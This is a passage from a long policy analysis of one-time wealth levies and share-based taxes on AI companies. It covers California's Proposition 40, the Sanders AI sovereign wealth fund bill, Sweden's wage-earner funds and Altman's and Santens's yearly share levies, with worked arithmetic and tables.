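| Hoover researchers, announced departures only | $67.5 billion |
| Hoover researchers, with further departures | $40 billion |

Page and Brin owned almost a quarter of all California billionaires' wealth, so much of the disagreement depended on where they lived on the residence date. Courts might also have struck down that date. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst predicted only "tens of billions of dollars" over several years, which covers nearly every figure in the table.

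### How a tax that raises $40 billion could lose $25 billion

The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* told voters that the measure would cost California $25 billion in the long run. A billionaire who leaves stops paying California income tax every year from then on, while the levy comes in only once. If the state loses L in the first year, and the loss grows at a rate g for ever, its present value is

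**loss = L/(r − g)**

where r is the rate at which the state discounts later money. This is the formula for the value of a company, with lost tax in place of profit. To turn a gain of $40 billion into a loss of $25 billion, the lost income tax must have a present value of $65 billion. If r is three percentage points above g, that takes a loss of about $2 billion a year. Boll and colleagues report that the Hoover researchers used a gap of 1.5 points, in which case about $1 billion a year is enough.

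The table applies the formula to several forecasts of the yearly loss.

| Income tax lost each year | Total if the loss lasts five years | Present value if permanent, gap of 3 points | Present value if permanent, gap of 1.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.15 billion (Boll and colleagues, main estimate) | $0.75 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $0.51 billion (Boll and colleagues, with more departures) | $2.6 billion | $17 billion | $34 billion |
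| $1 billion (Legislative Analyst's upper limit) | $5 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion |
| $2 billion | $10 billion | $67 billion | $133 billion |

The arithmetic is correct, and a state can lose money on a levy this way. But the result depends heavily on the gap between r and g, which nobody can observe, and on the assumption that the loss is permanent. The Hoover researchers ran 100,000 simulations with varied assumptions, and 71% showed a loss. That percentage depends on the range of assumptions they chose, so it is not the probability that California would have lost money.

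The size of the yearly loss is also doubtful. According to Boll and colleagues, the Hoover researchers assumed that billionaires pay income tax in proportion to their wealth. The richest pay far less than that. Page paid an average of $76 million a year from 2019 to 2025 and Brin $52 million, so losing both would cost the state about $130 million a year. The loss could be larger if they would otherwise have sold many shares while living in California, where the top tax rate on capital gains is 13.3%. But they might never have sold, and their heirs would owe no income tax on gains made before Page and Brin died.

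### How many billionaires the tax would have driven away

A billionaire could avoid the Proposition 40 tax only by leaving California before 1 January 2026. Anyone who left later would have owed the full amount and could have avoided only future taxes by moving. Galle and colleagues concluded that the tax gave billionaires no reason to leave after that date.

That holds only if owners believe there will be no second levy. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, studies of Spain and Switzerland, where regions set their own wealth taxes, suggest that a yearly tax one percentage point higher drives away around 8% to 10% of the people who pay it. By the upper figure, about 5% of owners would leave if they expected a 5% levy every ten years, equivalent to 0.5% a year, and about half would leave if they expected one every year. The Hoover researchers' last estimate implies that 58%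 of the taxable wealth disappears. Boll and colleagues object that the estimate sets the response to a 5% tax every year against the revenue from a single one.

The Spanish and Swiss figures are a rough guide at best. They come mostly from millionaires, and moving between Swiss cantons is easier than moving from California to Florida. State taxes on inheritances caused a 35% drop in how many of the 400 richest Americans died in the states that had them. Boll and colleagues calculate from this that a 5% levy announced years ahead might lose 21% of its tax base, although older billionaires move more readily than those who still run companies.

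Announced departures are weak evidence too. Lynsi Snyder, the owner of a burger chain, may have left California before the union filed its measure. The Hoover researchers cited Zuckerberg's announced move to Florida as a sign of more to come, but he later said he would stay in California for eight years. Some billionaires probably did leave because of the proposed tax. Unless they come back, the state loses their income tax even though the measure failed, so part of the cost of a levy comes from proposing it.

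A national levy would largely avoid this problem. US citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship must pay tax on all their unrealised gains, currently at 23.8%.

### The vote in November 2026

Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count on 9 November (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. Brin contributed more than $100 million of the opponents' money.

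On the same ballot, voters approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. It was ahead by 51.6% to 48.4% on 9 November. Lawmakers cannot override it, but voters can undo it in a later ballot, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Proposition 42 also bars most taxes that depend on where people lived before the tax took effect, which was how Proposition 40 was meant to tax people who had left the state.

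Californians did approve Proposition 3, which indefinitely extended a higher income tax rate on individuals earning more than $371,000, with the money going to education. In Washington state, voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

One election is not enough evidence that voters will tax income but not wealth. Proposition 3 continued a familiar tax, while Proposition 40 would have created the first tax of its kind in the country. Opponents of the wealth tax had far more money, and they had the support of the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and of traditional Democratic allies such as Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association. A voter could also favour a national wealth tax but reject one that billionaires might escape by moving to Nevada. A shift of three percentage points would have reversed the result, but the vote totals cannot show whether a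 smaller opposition campaign or a 2% rate would have been enough. The union offered Newsom that lower rate in June, without success.

### Why owners doubt that a levy will happen only once

A one-time levy leaves investment unharmed only if owners believe it will never be repeated, and time inconsistency gives them reason to doubt that. The data centre described earlier costs $10 billion and earns $1.1 billion a year, or 11%, for investors who need 8%. If they expect a 5% levy every ten years, it costs them an average of $50 million a year and lowers their return to 10.5%, which is still enough for them to build. If they expect the levy every year, it costs $500 million a year and lowers the return to 6%, which is too little. Doubt about whether the levy will be repeated therefore does the most harm to projects that were only just worth building. A data centre that earns 8.3%, for example,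 would return only 7.8% with a levy every ten years.

California has given owners some reason to doubt that a one-time tax would stay one-time. Voters approved higher income tax rates as a temporary measure in 2012, extended them in 2016 and made the extension indefinite in 2026. The levy's purpose would have added to the pressure to repeat it. According to the measure's text, the coming federal cuts to Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, would be up to $19 billion a year. A fund of $100 billion could replace that for about five years, and opponents predicted in the voter guide that politicians would then return for more. If the state had instead invested the money and paid out 5% a year, it could have spent $5 billion a year indefinitely, about a quarter of what it needed.

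The two sides also read the act differently. The Hoover researchers argued that it would permanently remove a limit on taxing financial assets from the state constitution, but the act set aside such limits "for the purpose of imposing the one-time tax". Lawmakers could have amended the act by a two-thirds vote only if the change furthered its purposes. The researchers feared that lawmakers could use this power to repeat the tax, while Galle and colleagues said that any further tax would need a new law or another public vote.

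Even if billionaires doubt that a wealth tax will be levied only once, the tax base need not collapse. When California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, about 535 of nearly 67,000 affected taxpayers left, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, and the number of people in those tax brackets has since grown significantly. If billionaires expect repeated levies anyway, a modest yearly tax may serve the state equally well. Boll and colleagues estimate that a permanent 1% wealth tax would still collect 88% of its potential revenue after some taxpayers left. On $2.3 trillion, that is about $20 billion a year, as much as Proposition 40 was supposed to raise in each of its five years, though the tax would slowly reduce the taxed fortunes.

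A government that imposed one levy and wrote a ban on further ones into its constitution at the same time would give owners more assurance than a promise alone. Californians adopted such a ban, Proposition 42, without the levy. SEIU-UHW plans to try again to pass a levy in 2028, so billionaires have two years' notice.

### What earlier levies achieved

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen studied past one-time taxes on wealth in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989). After the First World War, several European governments considered such levies to pay off their war debts. Parliaments argued over them for months or years, which gave owners time to move money abroad, and by the time a levy took effect there was often too little left to tax. Germany let owners pay its 1919 levy over decades, and inflation then made the instalments almost worthless. Eichengreen's main example of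 success was Japan after the Second World War, where rates reached 90%. Japan was under American occupation, and opponents had little power to delay the tax.

Eichengreen thought a government could impose a levy without destroying trust if it did so only in an emergency that everyone could verify and that it had not caused. Owners would then have no reason to expect another in normal times. The federal health cuts fit that description fairly well, since California did not make them. But supporters also justified Proposition 40 by how fast billionaires' wealth was growing and how little tax they paid on it, and both reasons could apply equally in 2031. A levy on AI wealth has the same problem. If AI keeps moving income to the owners of capital, the argument for taxing them will be stronger after the first levy than before it.

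### West Germany's levy of 1952

West Germany taxed wealth in response to a clearer emergency than California's. Some families had kept their factories and houses through the war, while others had lost everything to bombing or to expulsion from the east. Under the *Lastenausgleich*, or "equalisation of burdens", those who had kept their property helped to compensate those who had lost it. Owners owed half of their net wealth above an allowance. The government assessed that wealth as it stood on 21 June 1948, the day after its currency reform, so nothing owners did after the law passed in 1952 could change what they owed.

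Owners could bear such a high rate because they could pay in 120 quarterly instalments over 30 years. A business worth 1 million marks owed 500,000 marks, or about 16,700 marks a year before interest. If it earned 8% on its value, it made 80,000 marks a year and could pay out of profit. Owners as a group therefore did not have to sell assets in a poor country where few people had savings to buy them. The bill depended on wealth in 1948, so unlike an ordinary profit tax, it did not rise when a company expanded and earned more.

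German payments came to about 40% of one year's national income, according to research that Boll and colleagues cite. A similar French levy after the war raised 3.2%. Proposition 40 would have raised about 2.5% of California's yearly output.

Still, owners gave up much less than half of their wealth in real terms, because the instalments were fixed in marks while prices and incomes kept rising. With inflation of 3% a year, 30 equal payments without interest have the buying power of about 33% of the original wealth. For an owner who can earn 8% a year elsewhere, the payments have a present value of 19% of that wealth. If the business in the example grew by 10% a year, the last instalment would be about 0.1% of what the business was worth by then.

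The same terms would suit the owners of a fast-growing AI company very well. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, with an annual profit of $100 billion, owes half of its value over 30 years. Without interest, it could afford to pay the roughly $33 billion due each year, but at a discount rate of 8% those payments are worth only $375 billion today. To collect the full $1 trillion in today's money, the state would have to charge 8% interest. The company would then owe $89 billion a year, nearly all of its profit at the start, leaving little for new data centres.

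## The Sanders bill to take half the shares of large AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half of every large AI company through a levy paid in newly issued shares. The companies would need no cash to pay the levy. A sovereign wealth fund would keep the shares, vote with them and pay out 5% of their value each year.

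The idea for the bill comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares. They did not want the state to take a controlling stake, but they left the rate open, and Sanders set it at 50%.

In a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI companies built their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations that the public produced, mostly without getting permission or paying. The law professor Ilya Somin objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that almost every product relies on earlier people's knowledge, so the same argument could justify confiscating nearly anything. Somin thinks creators whose work was used illegally should sue for damages. The bill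 also only partly matches Sanders's argument, because it covers chip and robot makers that may never have trained a model on anyone's writing, and it would pay only Americans, although people all over the world wrote the training data.

### Which companies would owe the tax

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts (sales before costs) from activities related to:

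- data centres that develop or run AI at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a limit the Treasury would adjust each year
- robots that use AI to work partly or fully on their own in commerce or industry

Because the threshold depends on sales, companies that lose money would also owe the tax. A company valued at $10 billion, with AI sales of $250 million and a yearly loss of $400 million, would owe shares worth $5 billion. An income tax would collect nothing from it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider it an advantage that the tax reaches such companies, because young technology companies often report losses for years.

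A company would owe nothing until it crossed the threshold, and then it would owe half of its shares. If the company is worth $4 billion, the sale that takes it past $200 million would cost its owners $2 billion. Proposition 40 phases in its tax to avoid a jump like this. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* warns that companies would organise themselves around the threshold. A company could stay below it by turning customers away or delaying a product, but not by splitting into several companies under the same owners, because the bill counts those as one.

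The definition is broad enough to include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*. Such companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest of their business within 90 days, and the fund would receive shares only in the AI business. After that, the AI company could not lend to a company in another industry, own shares in it or share a director with it. Axios doubts that anyone can tell the two kinds of business apart. A company may, for example, use one data centre both to run its online shop and to rent out AI models.

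The separation rules seem stricter than their drafters intended. They bar any "entity engaged in any business other than" AI from holding an AI company. If the ban covers small shareholdings, banks and insurers could not own any shares in AI companies.

### How 100 shares become 200

Companies would have to pay the tax in new shares, so a company with 100 shares could not hand over 50 of them. *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, explains that the company would have to create 100 new shares and give them all to the fund, which would then own 100 out of 200. A founder with 20 shares would still have 20, but they would be 10% of the company instead of 20%, and each would be worth about half as much.

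The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion. If the founders hold shares with ten votes each, the fund would get as many of those shares as the founders have, and therefore half of all votes. It could block any proposal that needs a majority, as could the private shareholders if they all voted together.

Axios asks whether diluting pension funds and retirement accounts would take money from the people the bill is meant to help. The sponsor estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million people. Someone with $10,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose $5,000 and gain the same $20,600 claim on the fund as everyone else. People would lose overall only if they owned more than about $41,200 of AI shares, and few poorer households do. But people could not sell their claim on the fund as they can sell shares, and the claim is worth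 $20,600 only if the fund eventually pays out that much.

### The promise of $1,000 a person

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office says a 5% yearly dividend could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 each for 340 million people, before the cost of running the fund.

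The $7 trillion is less certain. It implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion, and it depends on which companies the bill covers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion before the flotations of late 2026. At that value, the payment would be about $370. The estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly after the levy as before.

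The bill lists health care, education, housing and the environment as uses for the $350 billion payout, alongside direct payments. If Congress spent half of the money on those four areas, the direct payment would fall to about $515 per person.

The bill authorises Congress to appropriate the 5%, but Congress would have to pass another law before anyone received money. The amount would rise and fall with share prices, because the payout rule uses the fund's average value over a single year. If AI shares fell by 40% for a year, the payment would drop from $1,029 to about $620.

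### Where the cash would come from

A fund can own $7 trillion of shares and still have little cash, because its regular income would be dividends and many AI companies pay small ones or none. The table shows the fund's dividend income at different dividend rates. The third row uses the 3.4% that Gabaix and Koijen assumed for the whole US market.

| Yearly dividend as a share of company value | Cash received by the fund | Cash per person |
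| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $206 |
| 3.4% | $238 billion | $700 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |

If AI companies' dividend yields were 0.5% to 1%, the fund would collect tens of billions of dollars a year, about $300 billion less than the promised 5% payout. Selling shares is the obvious way to fill the gap, but under the bill no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling and notes that the bill does not explain how the fund would make the payout. The wording may let the commission that runs the fund choose to sell, but then the clause would achieve little.

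The fund would have several other ways to raise cash:

- **Higher dividends.** The fund could use its votes to press for them. But private shareholders receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. Much of that money would otherwise pay for new data centres.
- **Loans.** Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares. If the fund borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% and added the interest to the debt, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. This is affordable if the shares grow quickly, but if they stay at $7 trillion, the debt would equal 60% of their value.
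- **Derivatives.** In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention financial contracts based on the shares. The fund could, for example, charge investors for the right to buy some of its shares at a fixed price later. It would then miss part of the gain if prices rose, and it might have to hand over the shares.
- **Ordinary taxes.** Congress could pay for the cheques out of general revenue, but then the shares would not be paying for them.

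Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue in the essay that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence, because its stake would be so large. The tax law scholar Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, is more doubtful because each sale would shrink the stake that is supposed to produce later revenue. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. That may still make it the largest shareholder, but it could no longer block a majority vote by itself. It would also have to sell about $350 billion of shares in the first year, more than four times Anthropic's record flotation. Selling that many shares would probably push down their price.

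Companies can also return money to shareholders by buying back shares instead of paying dividends. If the company with 200 shares buys 20 from private owners, the fund's stake rises from 50% to 56%, but the fund receives no cash unless it sells shares too.

### Why the tax would not happen only once

Sanders calls the levy a "one-time" tax, but the bill also requires a covered company to give the fund an equal number of free shares whenever it issues more. The requirement covers shares issued to employees, even if the company promised them before the law passed.

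A derivation from the bill's text shows how the matching rule would affect investment. Suppose a company is worth V, and the fund already owns half of it. The company sells new shares to outside investors to pay for a data centre that costs I. The data centre will be worth I + N, where N is its net value (its value minus its cost), so the company will then be worth V + I + N.

Because of the matching rule, the fund still owns half of the company after the sale, and all private shareholders together own the other half. The new investors will pay I only for shares worth I. The existing private owners therefore keep

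**(V + I + N)/2 − I**

Before the project they had V/2. The difference is

**change for existing private owners = (N − I)/2**

They avoid a loss only if the data centre is worth at least twice what it costs.

If a company worth $2 trillion raises $100 billion from new investors for a project worth $130 billion, it will be worth $2.13 trillion afterwards, and the private half will be worth $1.065 trillion. The new investors need $100 billion of that, which leaves the existing private owners with $965 billion, $35 billion less than they had. The fund gains $65 billion without contributing anything. The table compares this with other ways of paying for the same project.

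| How the company pays | Gain or loss for existing private owners | Gain for the fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New shares for outside investors | loss of $35 billion | $65 billion |
| Retained profit | gain of $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Debt | gain of $15 billion | $15 billion |

If a company pays for a project from retained profit, which is money it has earned and not paid out, half of that money in effect already belongs to the fund. The fund therefore bears half of the project's cost and receives half of the benefit. If the company borrows instead, the lenders get back what they lent plus interest, and the fund and the other shareholders each get half of the net value. In both cases, any project with a positive net value is worth building, as it would be without the bill.

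The rule would double the annual profit needed to justify building the $10 billion data centre in the earlier example, from 8% of its cost to 16%, or $1.6 billion. The data centre would earn only $1.1 billion a year, so existing private owners would lose about $3.1 billion if the company issued new shares to pay for it.

The bill would do most harm to companies that cannot yet pay for their own growth. Had it been in force in November 2026, Anthropic's private owners would have gained from its $81.3 billion flotation only if the company could turn the money into assets worth more than $162.6 billion. An established company with large profits could build a data centre without issuing shares. Companies without such profits might borrow more, which would leave them more vulnerable in a slump. The bill would also discourage paying staff in shares, because the fund would bear half the cost of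 a $1 million cash payment through its stake, while private owners would bear the full cost of $1 million in shares.

The drafters may have included the rule to stop companies from shrinking the public's stake by issuing cheap shares to insiders. A narrower rule could instead require companies to sell new shares at market price, or let the fund buy half of each issue on the same terms as everyone else. If the fund paid for its half, the extra charge would disappear.

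Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that a tax paid in shares would make AI less attractive to investors, and they expect less investment as a result. They think the profits investors expect from AI are probably large enough to withstand a new tax. But they wrote about a tax that each company pays once, whereas the matching rule raises the cost of new shares for as long as the company is covered.

### Who would bear the losses

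Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true in one sense, because the government would pay nothing for the shares and, since shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts, would owe nothing even if a company collapsed completely. Avi-Yonah adds that the government could wait for a recovery because it would never have to sell when prices are at their lowest.

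A company's losses fall on its shareholders, and the fund would be the largest of them. If AI shares lost half their value, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and the payout would fall from $1,029 to about $515 a person. In GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Bearer-Friend called the fund's money "all just gravy", because the tax would come on top of existing ones and no other programme would depend on it. That would be true in the first year, but after ten years of payments, families and health programmes might depend heavily on the money. If the fund had borrowed against its shares, it would still owe its debts after a crash.

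The government already has a large financial stake in these companies through future taxes. The Cato Institute's *The Government Has a Bigger Slice of Google Than Its Founders Do* puts the expected taxes on the profits of Google's parent company at $935 billion, against $547 billion for the shares of Brin and Page. In a slump, the government would lose tax revenue as well as part of the fund's value. The levy would also reduce later capital gains taxes, since private owners whose shares had halved in price would have smaller gains.

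The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue failing companies. In *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that lenders would watch the companies' risks less carefully because they would still expect the government to rescue the companies to protect its stake. The ban applies only to money in the fund, so Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

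### Whether courts would accept it as a tax

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Somin argues that calling the levy a tax does not exempt it from this rule, since otherwise the government could seize a house and call it a tax payable in land rights. Somin also considers it a taking even though the government would take only half the shares. The Supreme Court has found a taking even where New York required a building's owner to give up a small part of the roof for a cable box.

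Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones but confiscates none of them. The owners still lose as much value as if they had handed over half their shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz get more support from a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells, which it considered ordinary articles of commerce. Courts have tended to treat a demand for money or other interchangeable goods as a tax, and a demand for one specific asset as a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see this distinction as their main legal hurdle. Listed Microsoft shares are interchangeable, but no court has decided whether that is enough to make a demand for them a tax. A demand for rarely traded shares in a private company would be harder to defend.

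The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes other than income taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies. The bill describes its tax as an excise, a tax on an activity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think that label is possible but admit that the tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect.

A loss on the first point would defeat the bill's purpose, because the government would have to pay market value for the shares.

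### Whether companies could leave

The bill would still treat a US company that moved its headquarters abroad as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. This rule has an exception for groups with substantial business in their new home country.

These rules would stop a company from moving abroad only on paper, but researchers could still resign and start a company in London, and investors could put new money into a foreign competitor. The tax is not limited to American companies, so on its face a Chinese AI company with enough sales would also owe half its shares, though the Treasury would have little hope of collecting them.

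Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that public ownership might slow development, partly because public representatives could delay harmful projects. They consider slower development less dangerous than the harm AI already does. They also point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a highly regarded model in an economy where the state plays a larger role in managing companies. One successful company is weak evidence, especially since the government's exact relationship with DeepSeek is unknown.

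### Who would control the fund's votes

The seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

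The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would not be required to seek a high return. The fund's board representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Investors would probably pay less for shares as a result, which would reduce the payout. If share prices fell by 20%, each person would receive about $206 less a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept lower returns in exchange for public influence.

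Some of Sanders's allies object to giving the government this much power. The economist Dean Baker says in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that he is a big fan of Sanders, but he thinks President Trump has shown why the federal government should not help to run private businesses. Baker prefers higher corporate income taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks, according to Common Dreams. Avi-Yonah notes that Baker once proposed that companies give the government shares in place of corporate tax, so he seems to object to political control rather than to public shareholding itself.

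Defenders answer that the government is already taking stakes in companies, with fewer safeguards. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, count deals with more than two dozen companies under Trump, including one for a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and complain that the deals involved almost no public debate. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve and argue that a law would protect companies from sudden demands by a president.

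The commission would be less independent than the Federal Reserve Board. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally appoints only some of them. The seven commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so one president could appoint all of them at once. If the president's party also controlled Congress, that party's leaders would write every list of candidates.

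Avi-Yonah instead worries that the original proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz gives the public too little control. He sees regulation as the main reason for the state to own shares and would prefer a golden share, a special share that lets a government overrule the other owners. A fund with non-voting shares would avoid the danger Baker describes and still receive the same dividend per share. But it could not press for higher dividends or block decisions that harm the public, which Sanders wants it to do.

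### One owner for competing companies

The fund would own half of every large AI company, including direct competitors. If one company cut its prices to win customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other, and the lower prices would reduce the profits of both. The fund would therefore have less reason to want fierce competition than an owner of only one company.

The American Action Forum compares this with interlocking directorates, in which one person sits on the boards of two competitors, a practice US law generally prohibits. The bill makes fair competition one of the commission's goals and forbids it to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the fund's representatives must pursue the same goals.

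Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that public pension funds already own shares across whole industries. But those funds usually hold a small part of each company and cannot block a majority vote alone. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would help outsiders detect open coordination, but they would find it much harder to notice if every board had become slightly less eager to start a price war.

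### Where the bill stands

Public support looks high. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 US adults, 69% favoured forcing AI companies to transfer half their shares to a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc cautions that the wording of such questions affects the answers. Support could also fall during a campaign, since the owners of AI companies would have about 70 times as much at stake as the billionaires who faced Proposition 40.

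BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred it to its Finance Committee. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed a voluntary arrangement in which the public would receive a smaller stake.

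## Smaller or gradual share transfers: Sweden's wage-earner funds and the AI companies' proposals

The Sanders bill would take half of each large AI company at once. In the 1970s, Swedish trade unions proposed reaching the same level of ownership over several decades by making companies issue a few new shares to workers' funds every year. Sam Altman and the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens have proposed similar yearly share levies for the United States. OpenAI has discussed giving the government a single 5% stake.

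### Meidner's plan

From the 1950s, Swedish unions and employers set wages centrally, and weak companies had to give the same raises as successful exporters. The exporters could have afforded more, so wage restraint increased their profits, although local pay rises offset part of the gain. Rudolf Meidner, chief economist at the trade union confederation LO, had helped design this system and wanted workers as a group to receive something for their restraint.

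Meidner's 1975 plan covered companies with more than 50 or 100 employees, as Westerberg (2022) explains in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*. Each year, these companies would issue new shares worth 10% to 20% of their profits to union-run funds. They would keep their cash and could still invest it, but the existing owners' percentage stake would shrink. Meidner wanted control as well as income, and told a union magazine that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership".

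How fast control would pass to the unions depended on profits. Suppose a company worth 100 million kronor makes a profit of 10 million. A fifth of that is 2 million, so the fund receives new shares that make up 2% of the company. The old owners keep 98% after the first year and 98% of 98%, or about 96%, after the second. If p is the yearly profit as a fraction of the company's value, and s is the part of profit payable in shares, the old owners' stake after n years is

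**stake = (1 − s × p)ⁿ**

The table shows when this falls to half for s = 20%, if the company issues no other shares.

| Yearly profit as a share of company value | Part of the company transferred each year | Years until the fund owns half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 2% | 34 |
| 15% | 3% | 23 |
| 20% | 4% | 17 |

New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a range of 20 to 35 years, which fits profits of about 17% at the short end and 10% at the long end. The most successful companies would have passed to the unions first, and a company that never made a profit would have stayed in private hands.

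### The funds Sweden created

In 1978 LO and the Social Democrats, the party allied with the unions, published a joint report that limited the plan to companies with more than 500 employees. Parliament's 1983 law dropped compulsory share issues. Five regional funds opened in 1984 and bought shares on the stock exchange, using money from a small payroll contribution and a 20% tax on profits above an allowance. No fund could buy enough shares in a listed company to hold 8% of the votes, so the five together could not reach 40% through purchases.

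Business fought even this version. On 4 October 1983, between 80,000 and 100,000 people demonstrated against the funds in Stockholm. According to *Swedish business as a social movement?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, employers had borrowed methods of mass protest from the labour movement. Support among Social Democratic leaders was also weak. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was caught on camera writing a disparaging poem about the funds at his seat in parliament.

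A centre-right government closed the funds after winning the 1991 election. The funds then held about 20 billion kronor. Even together with two other public pension funds, they had owned only about 6% of the Stockholm exchange. About 10 billion kronor of the funds' money went to research and 6.5 billion to venture capital for smaller companies. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *What pushed Sweden away from socialism?*, one of the venture capital funds, Bure, became an important backer of private welfare businesses.

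Westerberg finds that the new government wanted to compensate companies for the tax they had paid and to stop the Social Democrats from restoring the funds. The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 and did not try to restore them. A later government can give away a public fund just as it can repeat a levy, so time inconsistency can hurt the public as well as owners. The Swedish funds may have been easy to close because their returns went to the pension system, so closing them did not end any direct payments to citizens.

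### What the Swedish funds reveal about investment

Researchers disagree mildly about how well the funds managed their money. Whyman (2007), in *The case for the Swedish wage-earner funds*, judged that they performed creditably against their financial targets. Westerberg, who used the funds' archives, found that they fell slightly short, and blamed inexperienced boards, limited investment opportunities and hostility from business. Official auditors put their returns about 5% below a share index. The choice of end date also affects the assessment, because Swedish shares lost 30% of their real value in 1990, just before the funds closed.

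These results concern the funds as investors and do not show whether the scheme made companies build fewer factories. Whyman found that the scheme had limited influence on the wider economy, which is unsurprising for funds of this size. Sweden was also deregulating much of its economy at the time, so a change in investment would be hard to trace to the funds.

Sweden never tested Meidner's original plan, since no company had to issue shares to the unions, so its experience cannot settle whether gradual dilution discourages investment. It shows that owners may fight a small scheme as hard as a large one if they expect it to grow.

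### Altman's and Santens's yearly levies

A levy based on profit would transfer ownership of AI companies slowly. The $2 trillion company in the earlier example earns 5% of its value a year, so Meidner's plan would take 69 years to transfer half of it. A company that reported losses would transfer no shares.

Altman's American Equity Fund, from his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, would avoid this by taxing value. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, companies above a certain size would owe 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. Altman also proposed a tax on land. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said that a wealth tax on people would be too difficult to run, whereas companies have a share price. The tax economist William Gale agreed that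 companies and land were good targets but worried that people could avoid tax by moving money into untaxed assets such as gold, art and yachts.

Payment in shares removes much of the valuation problem that Proposition 40 faced. A company that owes 2.5% of its shares owes the same number whatever their price, so officials would need a valuation only to decide whether the company was large enough to owe the tax.

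In *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, Santens proposes that companies with more than $100 million in revenue or market value increase their number of shares by 1.5% a year. A public fund would sell all the new shares within the year, a little each trading day, and pay out the cash the following year. Santens expects this to raise $1.44 trillion a year, or about $365 a month for each person.

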